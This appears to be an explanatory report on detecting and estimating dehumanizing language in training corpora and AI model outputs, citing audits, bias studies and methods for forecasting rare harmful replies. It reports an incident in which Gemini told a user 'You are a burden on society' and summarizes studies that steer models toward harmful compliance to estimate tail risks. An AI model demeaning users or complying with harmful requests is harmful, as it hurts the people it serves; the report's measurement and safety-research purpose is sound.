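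Leto, Vásquez and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanization of LGBTQ+ Groups in Sexual Interactions with ChatGPT*, applied similar measures to about 38,000 sexual messages that users had sent to ChatGPT. They removed ChatGPT's replies, so the study doesn't show how the chatbot itself talks. Two slang terms for gay men, one of them a slur, were farther from the disgust vector than any other LGBTQ term, probably because users writing erotica often used them to express desire. A measure based on surrounding words can therefore rate even a slur as harmless.

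### Language models as detectors

A language model reads whole sentences, so it should handle negation and quotation better than word vectors. In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Claude, GPT, Mistral and Qwen as detectors of dehumanization. Only Claude scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and only with an optimized setup. All four had more trouble separating dehumanization from related kinds of hate, such as derogation. The models also flagged too many statements about gay men and too few about refugees, so comparing groups by detector scores could be misleading.

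Those models are more than a year old, and current ones probably do better. But some of the confusion comes from the labels. The dataset by Engelmann and colleagues, for example, counts negative evaluation of a group as sufficient for dehumanization, so a detector trained on it will learn to classify ordinary hostility as dehumanizing.

In *Beyond the Explicit*, Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025) tried to cover subtler dehumanizing language. They collected labels for 16,000 posts in English and German, including posts that describe a group as childish or cold without using an offensive word. They argue that general toxicity classifiers miss such language because developers optimized them for open abuse and profanity. Models trained on the new dataset did better than models given only instructions or a few examples. However, the researchers selected posts that named a likely target group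 or used words such as "they", "those" and "these", so models can learn little from the dataset about abuse addressed to an unnamed "you".

### "You are a burden on society"

Gemini's sentence "You are a burden on society" shows how poorly the four elements fit this kind of abuse:

| Element | What a human reader would find | What the measure would register |
|---|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | Strong | "Burden" lowers the average pleasantness, but a long, polite reply around it would hide the effect |
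| Denial of agency | Arguable, since a burden is something others carry | Very little, because "are" describes no action |
| Moral disgust | Little or none | Nothing from "burden", which has no connection with dirt or sin |
| Vermin metaphor | None | No vermin word or anything close to one |

Only negative evaluation clearly registers, and "You're an idiot" would register there too. Another problem is that the vector measures need the name of a group. Word2vec would give "you" a single vector based on every use of the word in the corpus, and one cruel sentence would barely change it.

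Mendelsohn and Budak's method comes closer because it scores single messages and includes burdens among its metaphors. But if an assistant reassures a distressed user by writing "You are not a burden on anyone," the method could easily score that sentence much like one that calls someone a burden, because both contain the same metaphor. Assistants presumably write such reassurances far more often than they call people burdens, so most of the messages the method flagged would be false positives.

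The method would also have trouble detecting burden framing that contains neither an insult nor a metaphor. For example, an assistant might write, "Once your mother is gone, the family will finally be able to afford a holiday," which uses only polite words but presents her death as a way to save money.

A detector for assistant replies would have to read the whole conversation and recognize that the target can be a single person. It would also have to judge whether the reply treats that person as a burden to get rid of, and whether the assistant is asserting this, quoting it or rejecting it. A current language model can probably do this with detailed instructions, but even a small error rate would matter. If one reply in ten million is abusive and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real case, so people would still have to read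 what it flagged.

### Whether vermin talk expresses a belief

Mendelsohn and colleagues treat their scores as signs of dehumanizing attitudes, and Engelmann and colleagues describe dehumanization as the attitude behind some hate speech. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people who call others vermin really believe their targets aren't human.

In *Less Than Human* (2011) and later books, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues that people who dehumanize others think of them as human only in appearance, with the essence of a lower creature underneath. Kate Manne's point that it makes no sense to humiliate a rat counts against this view. Paul Bloom similarly argues that cruelty often depends on recognizing the victim's humanity, since only someone with a sense of dignity can be degraded. Smith replies that people can hold contradictory beliefs, and that persecutors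 see their victims as human and subhuman at the same time, which makes the victims seem monstrous.

The psychologist Harriet Over objected in 2021 that propagandists who call a group vermin often also call its members criminals or traitors, terms that apply only to humans. She also pointed out that people compare those they admire to animals. Assenmacher and colleagues cite her in noting that calling a man "strong like a lion" need not dehumanize him.

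The two sides disagree about what a speaker privately thinks, and the same sentence can fit either view. Someone could say "They are an infestation" because they believe it or only because they want to disgust an audience. Deciding between these explanations would take other evidence, such as how the speaker treats the victims or explains their behavior. A text measure can stay neutral because it scores how a sentence depicts people, which is the same in both cases. Researchers still have to decide that "infestation" degrades people and "lion" flatters them, but Smith and Manne could agree on that even if they disagree about what speakers believe.

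## How much dehumanizing text training corpora contain

Open training corpora contain a lot of hostile text about people, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of it is dehumanizing. The closest attempt is the dataset by Engelmann and colleagues, which covers film subtitles and political forums. Other audits count hate speech or extremism, and their results differ by a factor of about a hundred.

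### A count of dehumanizing paragraphs

Engelmann and colleagues gathered 565,304 English paragraphs. About 318,000 came from film and television subtitles, and 247,000 came from political forums in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. They selected the paragraphs by keyword, using names of religious, ethnic and sexual groups, animal terms such as "rats", and words of moral disgust such as "gross".

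They then ran two detectors. The baseline, which averages the pleasantness ratings of a paragraph's words and checks for the keywords, flagged 10.6% of the paragraphs. The other was HateBERT, a language model trained on hate speech, which the team fine-tuned on passages they had labeled by hand. It flagged 8.03%.

These figures look similar, but they aren't estimates of how common dehumanization is, because both detectors make mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged paragraphs that really are dehumanizing, and recall is the share of dehumanizing paragraphs that get flagged. Together they allow a correction:

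$$\text{estimated share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

| Per 1,000 paragraphs | Baseline | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 106 | 80 |
| Precision | 24.0% | 65.1% |
| Correctly flagged | 25 | 52 |
| Recall | 75.4% | 54.6% |
| Estimated dehumanizing paragraphs | 34 | 96 |

The baseline detector gives an estimate of about 3.4% and HateBERT gives about 9.6% for the same paragraphs, so at most one estimate can be right.

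The correction assumes that precision and recall are the same in the full collection as in the 918 labeled passages used to measure them, but the published figures suggest that they aren't. If the team scored both detectors on the same labeled passages, the baseline must have flagged about 3.7 times as many of them as HateBERT did. In the full collection, it flagged only 1.3 times as many, so precision or recall must have differed there for at least one detector. Precision is especially likely to change because it falls where real cases are rarer.

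The labels are also uncertain, because the two annotators' agreement was only about 0.49 out of 1. The team fine-tuned HateBERT on 90% of the labeled passages, so any overlap between those and the test passages would inflate its scores.

Even a correct estimate wouldn't apply to a whole training corpus. The team chose political forums because people often dehumanize each other there, and then kept paragraphs with keywords that suggested dehumanization. An ordinary corpus contains much more mundane text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues found that Google's patent search contributes more text than any other website to C4, a widely used filtered copy of Common Crawl.

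The keywords also make the dataset a poor guide to burden framing, because the target groups are religious, ethnic and sexual. A paragraph calling a disabled man a drain on taxpayers would be included only if it happened to contain one of the keywords.

### Audits of hate speech and extremism

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from a random 1% of the files in a late-2020 snapshot of Common Crawl. DELIMIT, a language model trained on social media, flagged 5.24% of the pages. HateSonar, an older statistical classifier, flagged 4.02%. A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38% when a page needed at least three matches. Requiring only one match would have raised that to 17.78%, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.16%.

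The three totals are close, but the detectors flagged different kinds of text. The word list found racial slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano didn't report precision or recall for their sample, so the totals can't be corrected for detection errors.

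Judging pages by their purpose gives a much lower figure. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues had GPT-4 Omni label one million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus. The model separated pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it. Pages promoting hate or violence made up 0.2% of the Common Crawl sample and 0.3% of each of the other two.

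On a hand-labeled test set, precision for this category was 73% and recall was 61%, so correcting for both would raise the figures by about a fifth. But the team deliberately filled that test set with harmful pages. Precision is probably lower on random pages, which would bring the estimate back down.

The most recent audit is *Beyond the pale* (2026), by Nikolaev and Mattheis. They took 200,000 random documents from Dolma, the open corpus behind the OLMo models, and used several language models to check whether each document met any of three definitions of extremism. The strictest model, Gemma 4, flagged 390, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 of them. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the confirmed texts. She classified ten as extremist and six as hate speech. Others were news reports or political arguments she couldn't place without more context.

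From this, they estimated that about 100 of the 200,000 documents, or 1 in 2,000, were extremist or hateful. They call this a lower bound because they had no practical way to recheck the documents that the models had rejected. Dolma has about 5 billion documents other than code, so the same rate would mean 2.5 million extremist or hateful documents. If the estimate is ten times too high, there would still be about 250,000.

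| Audit | Corpus | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl | Pages flagged by hate-speech detectors | 4.0% to 6.4% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl, C4, FineWeb | Pages promoting hate or violence | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis | Dolma | Extremist or hateful documents | At least 0.05% |

The figures probably differ mostly because the audits used different definitions and detectors, since all of these corpora draw heavily on Common Crawl. The share of dehumanizing text could be lower than any of these figures, because plenty of hate speech doesn't dehumanize its targets. It could also be higher, because none of the audits counted text that describes people as burdens without expressing open hatred.

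### Old books and newspapers

Many of the American eugenicists' lectures and journal articles are now out of copyright, which makes them attractive to developers who want to avoid legal disputes. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied Common Corpus, a large multilingual collection of public-domain text. Most of it dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before eugenics was most popular, but such a collection could include documents like Fernald's 1912 address.

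Ordinary toxicity classifiers work badly on this material. The one the team tested gave higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". A list of bad words did no better. In one collection of old newspapers, every use of "bitch" the team found referred to a dog or another female animal.

The team instead had Llama 3.1 score 2 million samples from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias about race, gender, religion and ability. In each category except violence, generally less than 5% of samples scored above zero. Bias about ability, the category that should include contempt for disabled people, was especially rare. Only 2.1% of samples scored above zero for it, even in a training set the team enriched with toxic samples. Such writing may be rare in these books, or Llama may have failed to detect it when the tone was scholarly. The team had only 15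 hand-scored passages to check the model against.

Their filtering rules would let a lot of polite contempt through. A text that clearly expresses a biased belief without being very aggressive scores 2 in the relevant category, and it counts as non-toxic if it scores 0 in the others. The pipeline sends a text for rewriting only if its total across the five categories reaches 7. A tract that argued for killing disabled people could score the maximum of 3 for ability and 3 for violence, and with a total of 6 it would stay in the corpus with a content warning.

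The team chose this leniency because public-domain text is scarce and they wanted to preserve its historical character. The content warning also explains why a passage may be harmful, so a model trains on the rhetoric together with an objection to it.

### How filters work and what they miss

The simplest filters drop every page from websites on a blocklist. These lists mostly target pornography and would do little about extremism. Nikolaev and Mattheis found that no two of their extremist and hateful documents came from the same site, and that many were comments on message boards or general information sites. But their sample also contained five documents from Kiwi Farms, a notorious forum that a blocklist could easily have excluded.

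Word blocklists drop any page that contains a forbidden word. C4's makers used a list originally compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics. They also checked by hand a sample of removed pages that mentioned "gay" and found that 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

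The same list removed 42% of documents that a dialect classifier identified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it identified as White-aligned English. One reason is that a word can be a slur in one community and friendly in another.

Classifiers score each page and drop those above a threshold. They can catch hostile sentences that contain no forbidden word, but they are usually trained on short, openly hostile social media posts. According to Arnett and colleagues, Dolma's makers had already filtered the corpus with a hate classifier, so the extremist documents in the 2026 audit are ones that the classifier missed.

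Quality scores measure how closely a page resembles good writing. One common method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and calculates how surprising it finds each page. This measure is called perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave each of the page's *N* tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. A lower perplexity means the page reads more like Wikipedia.

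Luccioni and Viviano used this score to divide their sample into thirds. The most Wikipedia-like third had much less pornography than the whole sample but a similar share of pages flagged as hate speech. Only 0.08% of its pages contained ten or more sexual terms, compared with 0.73% of the whole sample. DELIMIT flagged 5.77% of the third as hate speech, slightly more than in the whole sample, while HateSonar flagged 3.47%, compared with 4.02% of the whole sample.

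Text that politely describes people as burdens could pass all of these filters. For example, a policy essay might say, "An honest budget would admit that residents with severe dementia give nothing back." The sentence contains no forbidden word and could easily appear on a respectable website. Its tone is calm enough for a hate classifier to miss it, and its grammar would earn it a good quality score. This is an inference from how the filters work, since nobody seems to have tested them on sentences like this. Nikolaev and Mattheis found a related case, a text meant to make extremist ideas seem normal. They note that people often word such texts to avoid breaking platforms' rules.

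Filters still remove harmless speech by minorities. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 open corpora. Their classifier found it in as few as 0.007% of documents in a general-purpose corpus. They also tested 16 automatic filters, including recent ones, and 13 were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

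Some of the remaining text was imitation. Three native speakers read samples from C4 and judged that about half of the texts with features of the dialect probably weren't written by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts. The readers rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones, so that figure is weak. There is stronger evidence that filtering can remove much of what a group's members write while leaving in what other people write about them. Testing whether this makes a model more contemptuous would require experiments that change the training data.

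### Text that quotes or condemns

Much of the dehumanizing language in a corpus appears in text that doesn't endorse it. In the audit by Mendu and colleagues, pages that reported on or discussed hate and violence outnumbered pages that promoted them by about six to one in Common Crawl and twelve to one in FineWeb. Filtering for quality raises this ratio because it keeps more news, health and legal pages. The audit's labeling model most often mislabeled pages that reported someone else's hateful statement.

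A word search doesn't separate pages that use dehumanizing language from pages that quote or explain it. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. When they searched for "halt die Fresse", rude German for "shut up", the top results included a translation page and a shop listing for a mug. In an English corpus, their search for "vaccines cause autism" returned several pages explaining that vaccines don't. A search for "useless eaters" would probably return many history lessons too.

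Both kinds of page expose a model to dehumanizing language. A critical note above a quotation, like the one above the extract from Binding and Hoche's tract, can also teach the model to connect the rhetoric with condemnation. But a condemnation after a long quotation doesn't affect how the model learns to predict the quoted words, because it predicts each word only from the text before it.

Sometimes a page republishes hateful text to expose it but doesn't include any condemnation. One of the sites that supplied extremist or hateful text to Dolma is an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist communities. Its publishers presumably wanted to expose these groups, but a page containing only the chat log would give a model much the same training text as the original conversation.

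An estimate of how much text advocates dehumanization should exclude quotations and criticism. These still expose a model to the vocabulary, so an estimate of exposure should include them and would be much higher. The labels by Engelmann and colleagues exclude retellings, which makes them closer to a count of advocacy, although the dataset also includes lines spoken by film characters.

### Corpora that outsiders can't check

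All of these audits used open corpora. Outsiders can't audit the training data of closed laboratories, and even some companies that release their models keep the data private. Deas and colleagues, for example, report that they couldn't analyze the corpora behind GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have trained on documents found in Dolma, because most of Dolma comes from commonly used sources such as Common Crawl and C4. This inference is reasonable for the raw material, but a company may have removed the worst text before training, or added books, licensed archives and private data that no outsider has seen. The open audits therefore make it likely that systems such as Gemini and Yuanbao trained on some dehumanizing text, but they don't show how much or which passages.

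The companies could check their own training data fairly easily. Exact-phrase searches on the index that Altemir Marinas and colleagues built took less than a fifth of a second on average. With a similar index of Gemini's training data, Google could look up "a burden on society" and see how often it appears and whether the surrounding pages endorse it. Google does not appear to have published such a search.

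## Sampling models to see what appears without a request

Outsiders can't search Gemini's training data, but they can collect thousands of a model's outputs and look for dehumanizing language there. Researchers were sampling model outputs before chat assistants were common, but almost all of them counted something other than dehumanization. Most of their samples were also far too small to catch a reply as rare as the one Gemini sent.

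### Base models with an empty prompt

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested what models write without a request. They gave five base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, only the marker that opens a text, and collected 10,000 snippets of up to 20 tokens from each. Perspective, a commercial classifier, scored each snippet from 0 to 1, roughly the probability that a reader would find it rude or disrespectful. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

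The highest toxicity score rose with sample size. In an average batch of 100 snippets, the most toxic one scored above 0.5 for all five models, and in an average batch of 1,000 it scored above 0.9 for most of them.

This follows from chance alone. If each snippet has a probability *p* of being toxic, the probability that a batch of *n* contains at least one toxic snippet is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic snippet in a batch of 25, which implies that about 1.6% of its snippets were toxic. At that rate, a batch of 100 would have an 80% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 1,000 would almost certainly contain several.

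Toxic documents made up 4.3% of GPT-2's training corpus and 2.1% of an open replica of it. A 20-token snippet has less room for an insult than a whole document, so a model that simply imitated its corpus might well produce toxic snippets 1.6% of the time. The toxicity of a base model's output clearly depends on its training data. When Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 non-toxic documents, the chance of a toxic snippet in a batch of 25 fell from 33% to 9%. When they used toxic documents instead, it rose to 93%.

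The team also gave the models the beginnings of 100,000 sentences from the web. Even when the beginning was harmless, each model had roughly an even chance of producing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts. Some of the harmless beginnings that most reliably led to toxic text ended with an opening quotation mark or words such as "full of".

These toxicity scores don't measure dehumanization, and nobody reported how many of the toxic snippets described people as vermin or burdens. Perspective also tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention minorities, such as "I'm a gay man."

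### What changed with assistants

The empty-prompt test works poorly on assistants, because an assistant nearly always has a user's message to answer and post-training has taught it to answer politely. It usually responds kindly when asked directly about its attitudes. In *Geriatric Attitude of ChatGPT4.o and Its Evaluation by Social Workers*, Cheng and Vinge (2025) gave GPT-4o a questionnaire about older patients that included negative statements such as "Treatment of chronically ill old patients is hopeless". Its average agreement with the negative statements was 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, lower than the scores of medical students, residents and neurologists in earlier studies.

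A questionnaire only shows how a model responds when asked about its own attitudes. Some researchers therefore give the model an ordinary writing prompt that doesn't mention race, age or any other identity, and look at which people appear in the result.

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories this way in 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Half the prompts involved no difference in power, such as a request for a story about an American student who excels in science. In the other half, one character helped or directed another, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". The researchers estimated each character's race from the first name, using Florida voter records in which 27 million people had stated their race.

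In the stories without a power difference, characters from minority groups appeared less often than their share of the US population would predict. The shortfall ranged from 33% for Pacific Islanders to 78% for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, both in stories about work. When the prompt called for someone who needed help, they appeared much more often. The study measures this with a subordination ratio:

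$$R_{\text{sub}} = \frac{\text{share of subordinate characters who belong to the group}}{\text{share of dominant characters who belong to the group}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the weaker role. The same calculation works for single names, as these counts from the classroom stories show:

| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
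| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 | No star students |

In one of Claude 2.0's stories, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, in Spanish, which is her first language.

The prompts probably inflated these ratios. They describe the star student as American and give the struggling student no nationality. A model that associates "American" with names like Sarah and John would tend to put Maria in the other role, even if it didn't associate her name with poor grades. The prompts also specified a struggling student, so the model supplied only that student's identity.

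Shieh, Vassel and colleagues explain why research has moved to such indirect tests in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, a revised version of the study. They write that guardrails and reinforcement learning from human feedback have made models better at "masking explicit biases". "Masking" implies that the bias is still there, which counting characters in stories can't establish.

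### Migrants, older people and disabled people

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a non-American nationality. In the stories with a power difference, these characters were 61.5 times as likely to be subordinate as dominant. Many were patients in poor or war-torn countries saved by an American doctor or nurse, or new employees from India mentored by an American programmer.

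Much of the 61.5 comes from the prompts, which had already made the dominant character American. The researchers recognized this and had GPT-4.1 Nano write 292,500 more stories in which the dominant character came from each of 195 countries in turn. Only 172 of these stories gave another character a different nationality. Prompts about Americans produced 21 of the 172, and no other country's prompts produced more than six. This suggests that the model associates Americans especially with helping foreigners, but the numbers are small and come from a single model.

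Older people are the group most relevant to the Gemini case. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 write 594 stories about everyday subjects such as online banking and making friends. They requested a story for an older adult in a third of the prompts, for a younger adult in another third and for "a person" in the rest.

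When the prompt gave no age, the median main character was 30. Only 15 of those 198 characters were 60 or older, and all 15 came from Gemini. Stories about older adults often dwelt on dead spouses, old routines and confusing technology. A younger character helped the older one in about 55% of them. Some of the help was controlling, as when a smart refrigerator tells its owner, "I have locked the protein drawer for your protection". Still, older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories and younger characters in 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

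Sojib and colleagues distinguish hostile ageism, which involves resenting older people and often portraying them as burdens, from benevolent ageism, which involves treating them warmly but assuming they can't cope. The stories mostly show the benevolent kind. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Chen and others, which found that language models expressed less hostile ageism than people but about as much benevolent ageism. *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model* fits this pattern, reporting that GPT-4o described people over 60 as warmer, less competent and less assertive than younger people, and more like one another.

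*Ageism toward older adults during COVID-19* describes both a "burden narrative" and a "vulnerability narrative" in media coverage of the pandemic. If assistants' stories reflected how often each narrative appears in such coverage, some should contain resentment toward older people. Their stories seem to follow the vulnerability narrative much more closely, possibly because of post-training.

Portrayals of disabled people can be too flattering. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, asked three models to write social media posts as people with various disabilities, and compared them with Reddit posts by disabled people. The models' posts were much more cheerful than the real ones, which often described serious difficulties. The models also wrote about careers and entertainment more often when the prompt didn't mention a disability. Because the other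 prompts named the disability, this study doesn't show what models write when nobody raises the subject. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that models tend to portray disabled people as dependent and sometimes treat disability as something to fix.

There seems to be no comparable study of how assistants describe homeless people. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label prejudice in what people said online and at city council meetings, but didn't examine the models' own descriptions. No one appears to have counted how often assistants frame any group as a burden when answering ordinary questions.

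### Demeaning portrayals and open dehumanization

These studies show that assistants can be condescending without being asked, but condescension differs from dehumanization. For example, the line "Margaret's grandson set up her banking app, which was beyond her" in a story would be demeaning, but it presents Margaret as a person her grandson cares about, not as an object or a cost.

Almost all the published findings are about portrayals of this kind. A story in which a daughter overrules her father "for his own safety" comes closer to dehumanization, because denial of agency is one of the four elements that Mendelsohn and colleagues measured. But the father is still a human being in the story, and his daughter wants him to live.

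Some of these stories portray help in a way that is almost the opposite of burden framing. In one by Claude 2.0, a social worker named Sara arranges food and electricity for Jamal, who has lost his job. When he thanks her, she says that helping people is her calling. The story gives the Black man the dependent role but never suggests that anyone would be better off without him.

Fiction also complicates the count. If an assistant writes a story in which a greedy nephew calls his aunt a drain on the estate, the insult expresses the character's view rather than the assistant's. Requests for advice, such as how to divide the cost of a parent's care, would be a better test of whether the assistant itself describes people as burdens.

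### Why ordinary tests miss rare replies

Suppose that testers collect 100,000 replies to ordinary questions and find no dehumanizing ones. The true rate could still be well above zero, because they may have been lucky. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, they can ask which rate would give them only a 5% chance of finding nothing:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the answer is

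$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, if none of 100,000 sampled replies is dehumanizing, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion replies would include 30,000 dehumanizing ones.

| Replies tested, none of them bad | Highest plausible rate | Bad replies per billion at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 594 | About 1 in 200 | 5 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
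| 500,000 | 6 in 1 million | 6,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The first row matches the number of stories in the study by Sojib and colleagues. Even if none of those stories contained burden framing, that would reveal very little about rare replies.

The rule also holds only if the detector catches every bad reply. If it catches only half, the highest plausible rate doubles. And it requires testers to draw their conversations at random from real use, which they rarely do. The 594 stories came from just 66 prompts. Few testers would think to write a conversation like the Gemini one, which had about twenty messages on elder care and ended with a badly pasted test question.

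An average rate also doesn't show which conversations carry the risk. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every conversation carries the same tiny risk, or that one unusual conversation in 100,000 produces abuse every time. In the first case, the developer would have to change the model's general behavior. In the second, it might be enough to find the unusual conversation and fix how the model responds to it, but if a test left that conversation out, no number of sampled replies would reveal the problem.

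### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query can be risky even if it has never produced a bad reply. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply to it shows the behavior in question:

$$p(x) = P(\text{reply shows the behavior} \mid \text{query } x)$$

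Most queries in a test have extremely low elicitation probabilities, but a few have much higher ones. The method measures how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the set of queries grows, then extends the trend to sets too large to test.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows a power law:

$$-\log Q(n) = C \, n^{-k}$$

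The researchers estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate rare floods.

An invented example shows what it predicts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank to two-thirds of its size when *n* grew tenfold. Under the power law, it shrinks by the same proportion every time:

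| One query in... | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A test that sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would very probably have found nothing wrong. But if a product received 100,000 such queries, about one of them could be expected to produce the behavior once in every 60 replies to it.

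To combine the risks of many queries, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behavior when each gets one reply:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

They tested the method on versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, using queries meant to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, though, the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

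### Sampling from a deliberately worse model

The obvious way to measure a small probability that a query elicits some behavior is to ask the same query many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests and five small, safety-trained open models. When they took only the most likely reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some harmful replies appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

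Taking so many samples for every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They first made an unsafe version of the model by steering it, which means adding a direction to its internal activations while it runs, in this case one that makes harmful replies more likely. They then sampled from the unsafe version and corrected for the difference:

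$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)} \, h(x_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of sampled replies, and *h* is 1 if a judge model rates the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction compares how likely the original model and the unsafe version are to write that exact reply.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as 0.0001. The 10 add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 replies sampled gives an estimated rate of 1 in a million for the original model. Sampling that model directly would take about 3 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

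In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling to get matching results, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The direct estimates used for comparison came from 10,000 replies per query, which is too few to test the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. One user on X said that an extra space at the end of a message could have made Gemini hostile. The finding makes that explanation a little more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

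### Applying these methods to dehumanizing replies

Neither study answers the question about unprompted dehumanization. They mostly tested whether models comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions, but also tested for power-seeking, false statements and flattery. Jones and colleagues' misuse queries were designed to extract dangerous information, and all 313 requests in Angell and colleagues' main test were harmful. A model that complies with one harmful request in 10,000 may or may not be much less likely to call someone's mother a burden in a conversation about care homes, since the two failures could have quite different causes.

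The same methods could be used to study language that frames people as burdens. Researchers could collect thousands of ordinary conversations about pensions, disability benefits, asylum and elder care, and use a judge that recognizes this framing. They could then estimate how likely each conversation is to elicit it and forecast the worst case among many millions of conversations. Importance sampling requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders could use it on open models but not on Gemini.

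The hardest part would be making a suitable unsafe version. If the original model's rare failures were calm remarks about how much a family would save after a death, a version steered toward open insults might almost never produce them. The estimate would then probably be too low, and researchers couldn't tell from the number alone. They would need to steer toward polite contempt as well as open abuse, and compare the results with direct sampling wherever failures are common enough to observe.

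## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Sampling shows how often a model writes hostile text, but not which training documents made that text likely. The most direct way to find out is to train several models that differ only in their pretraining data, give them all the same post-training and compare their replies. If the models trained on hostile text produce hostile replies more often than the others, that text caused the difference and post-training didn't remove it.

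Comparing released models can't establish whether dehumanizing language in pretraining data causes assistants to produce it unprompted. Gemini and Llama have different corpora, but they also differ in size, design and post-training, and any of these could explain a difference in their replies.

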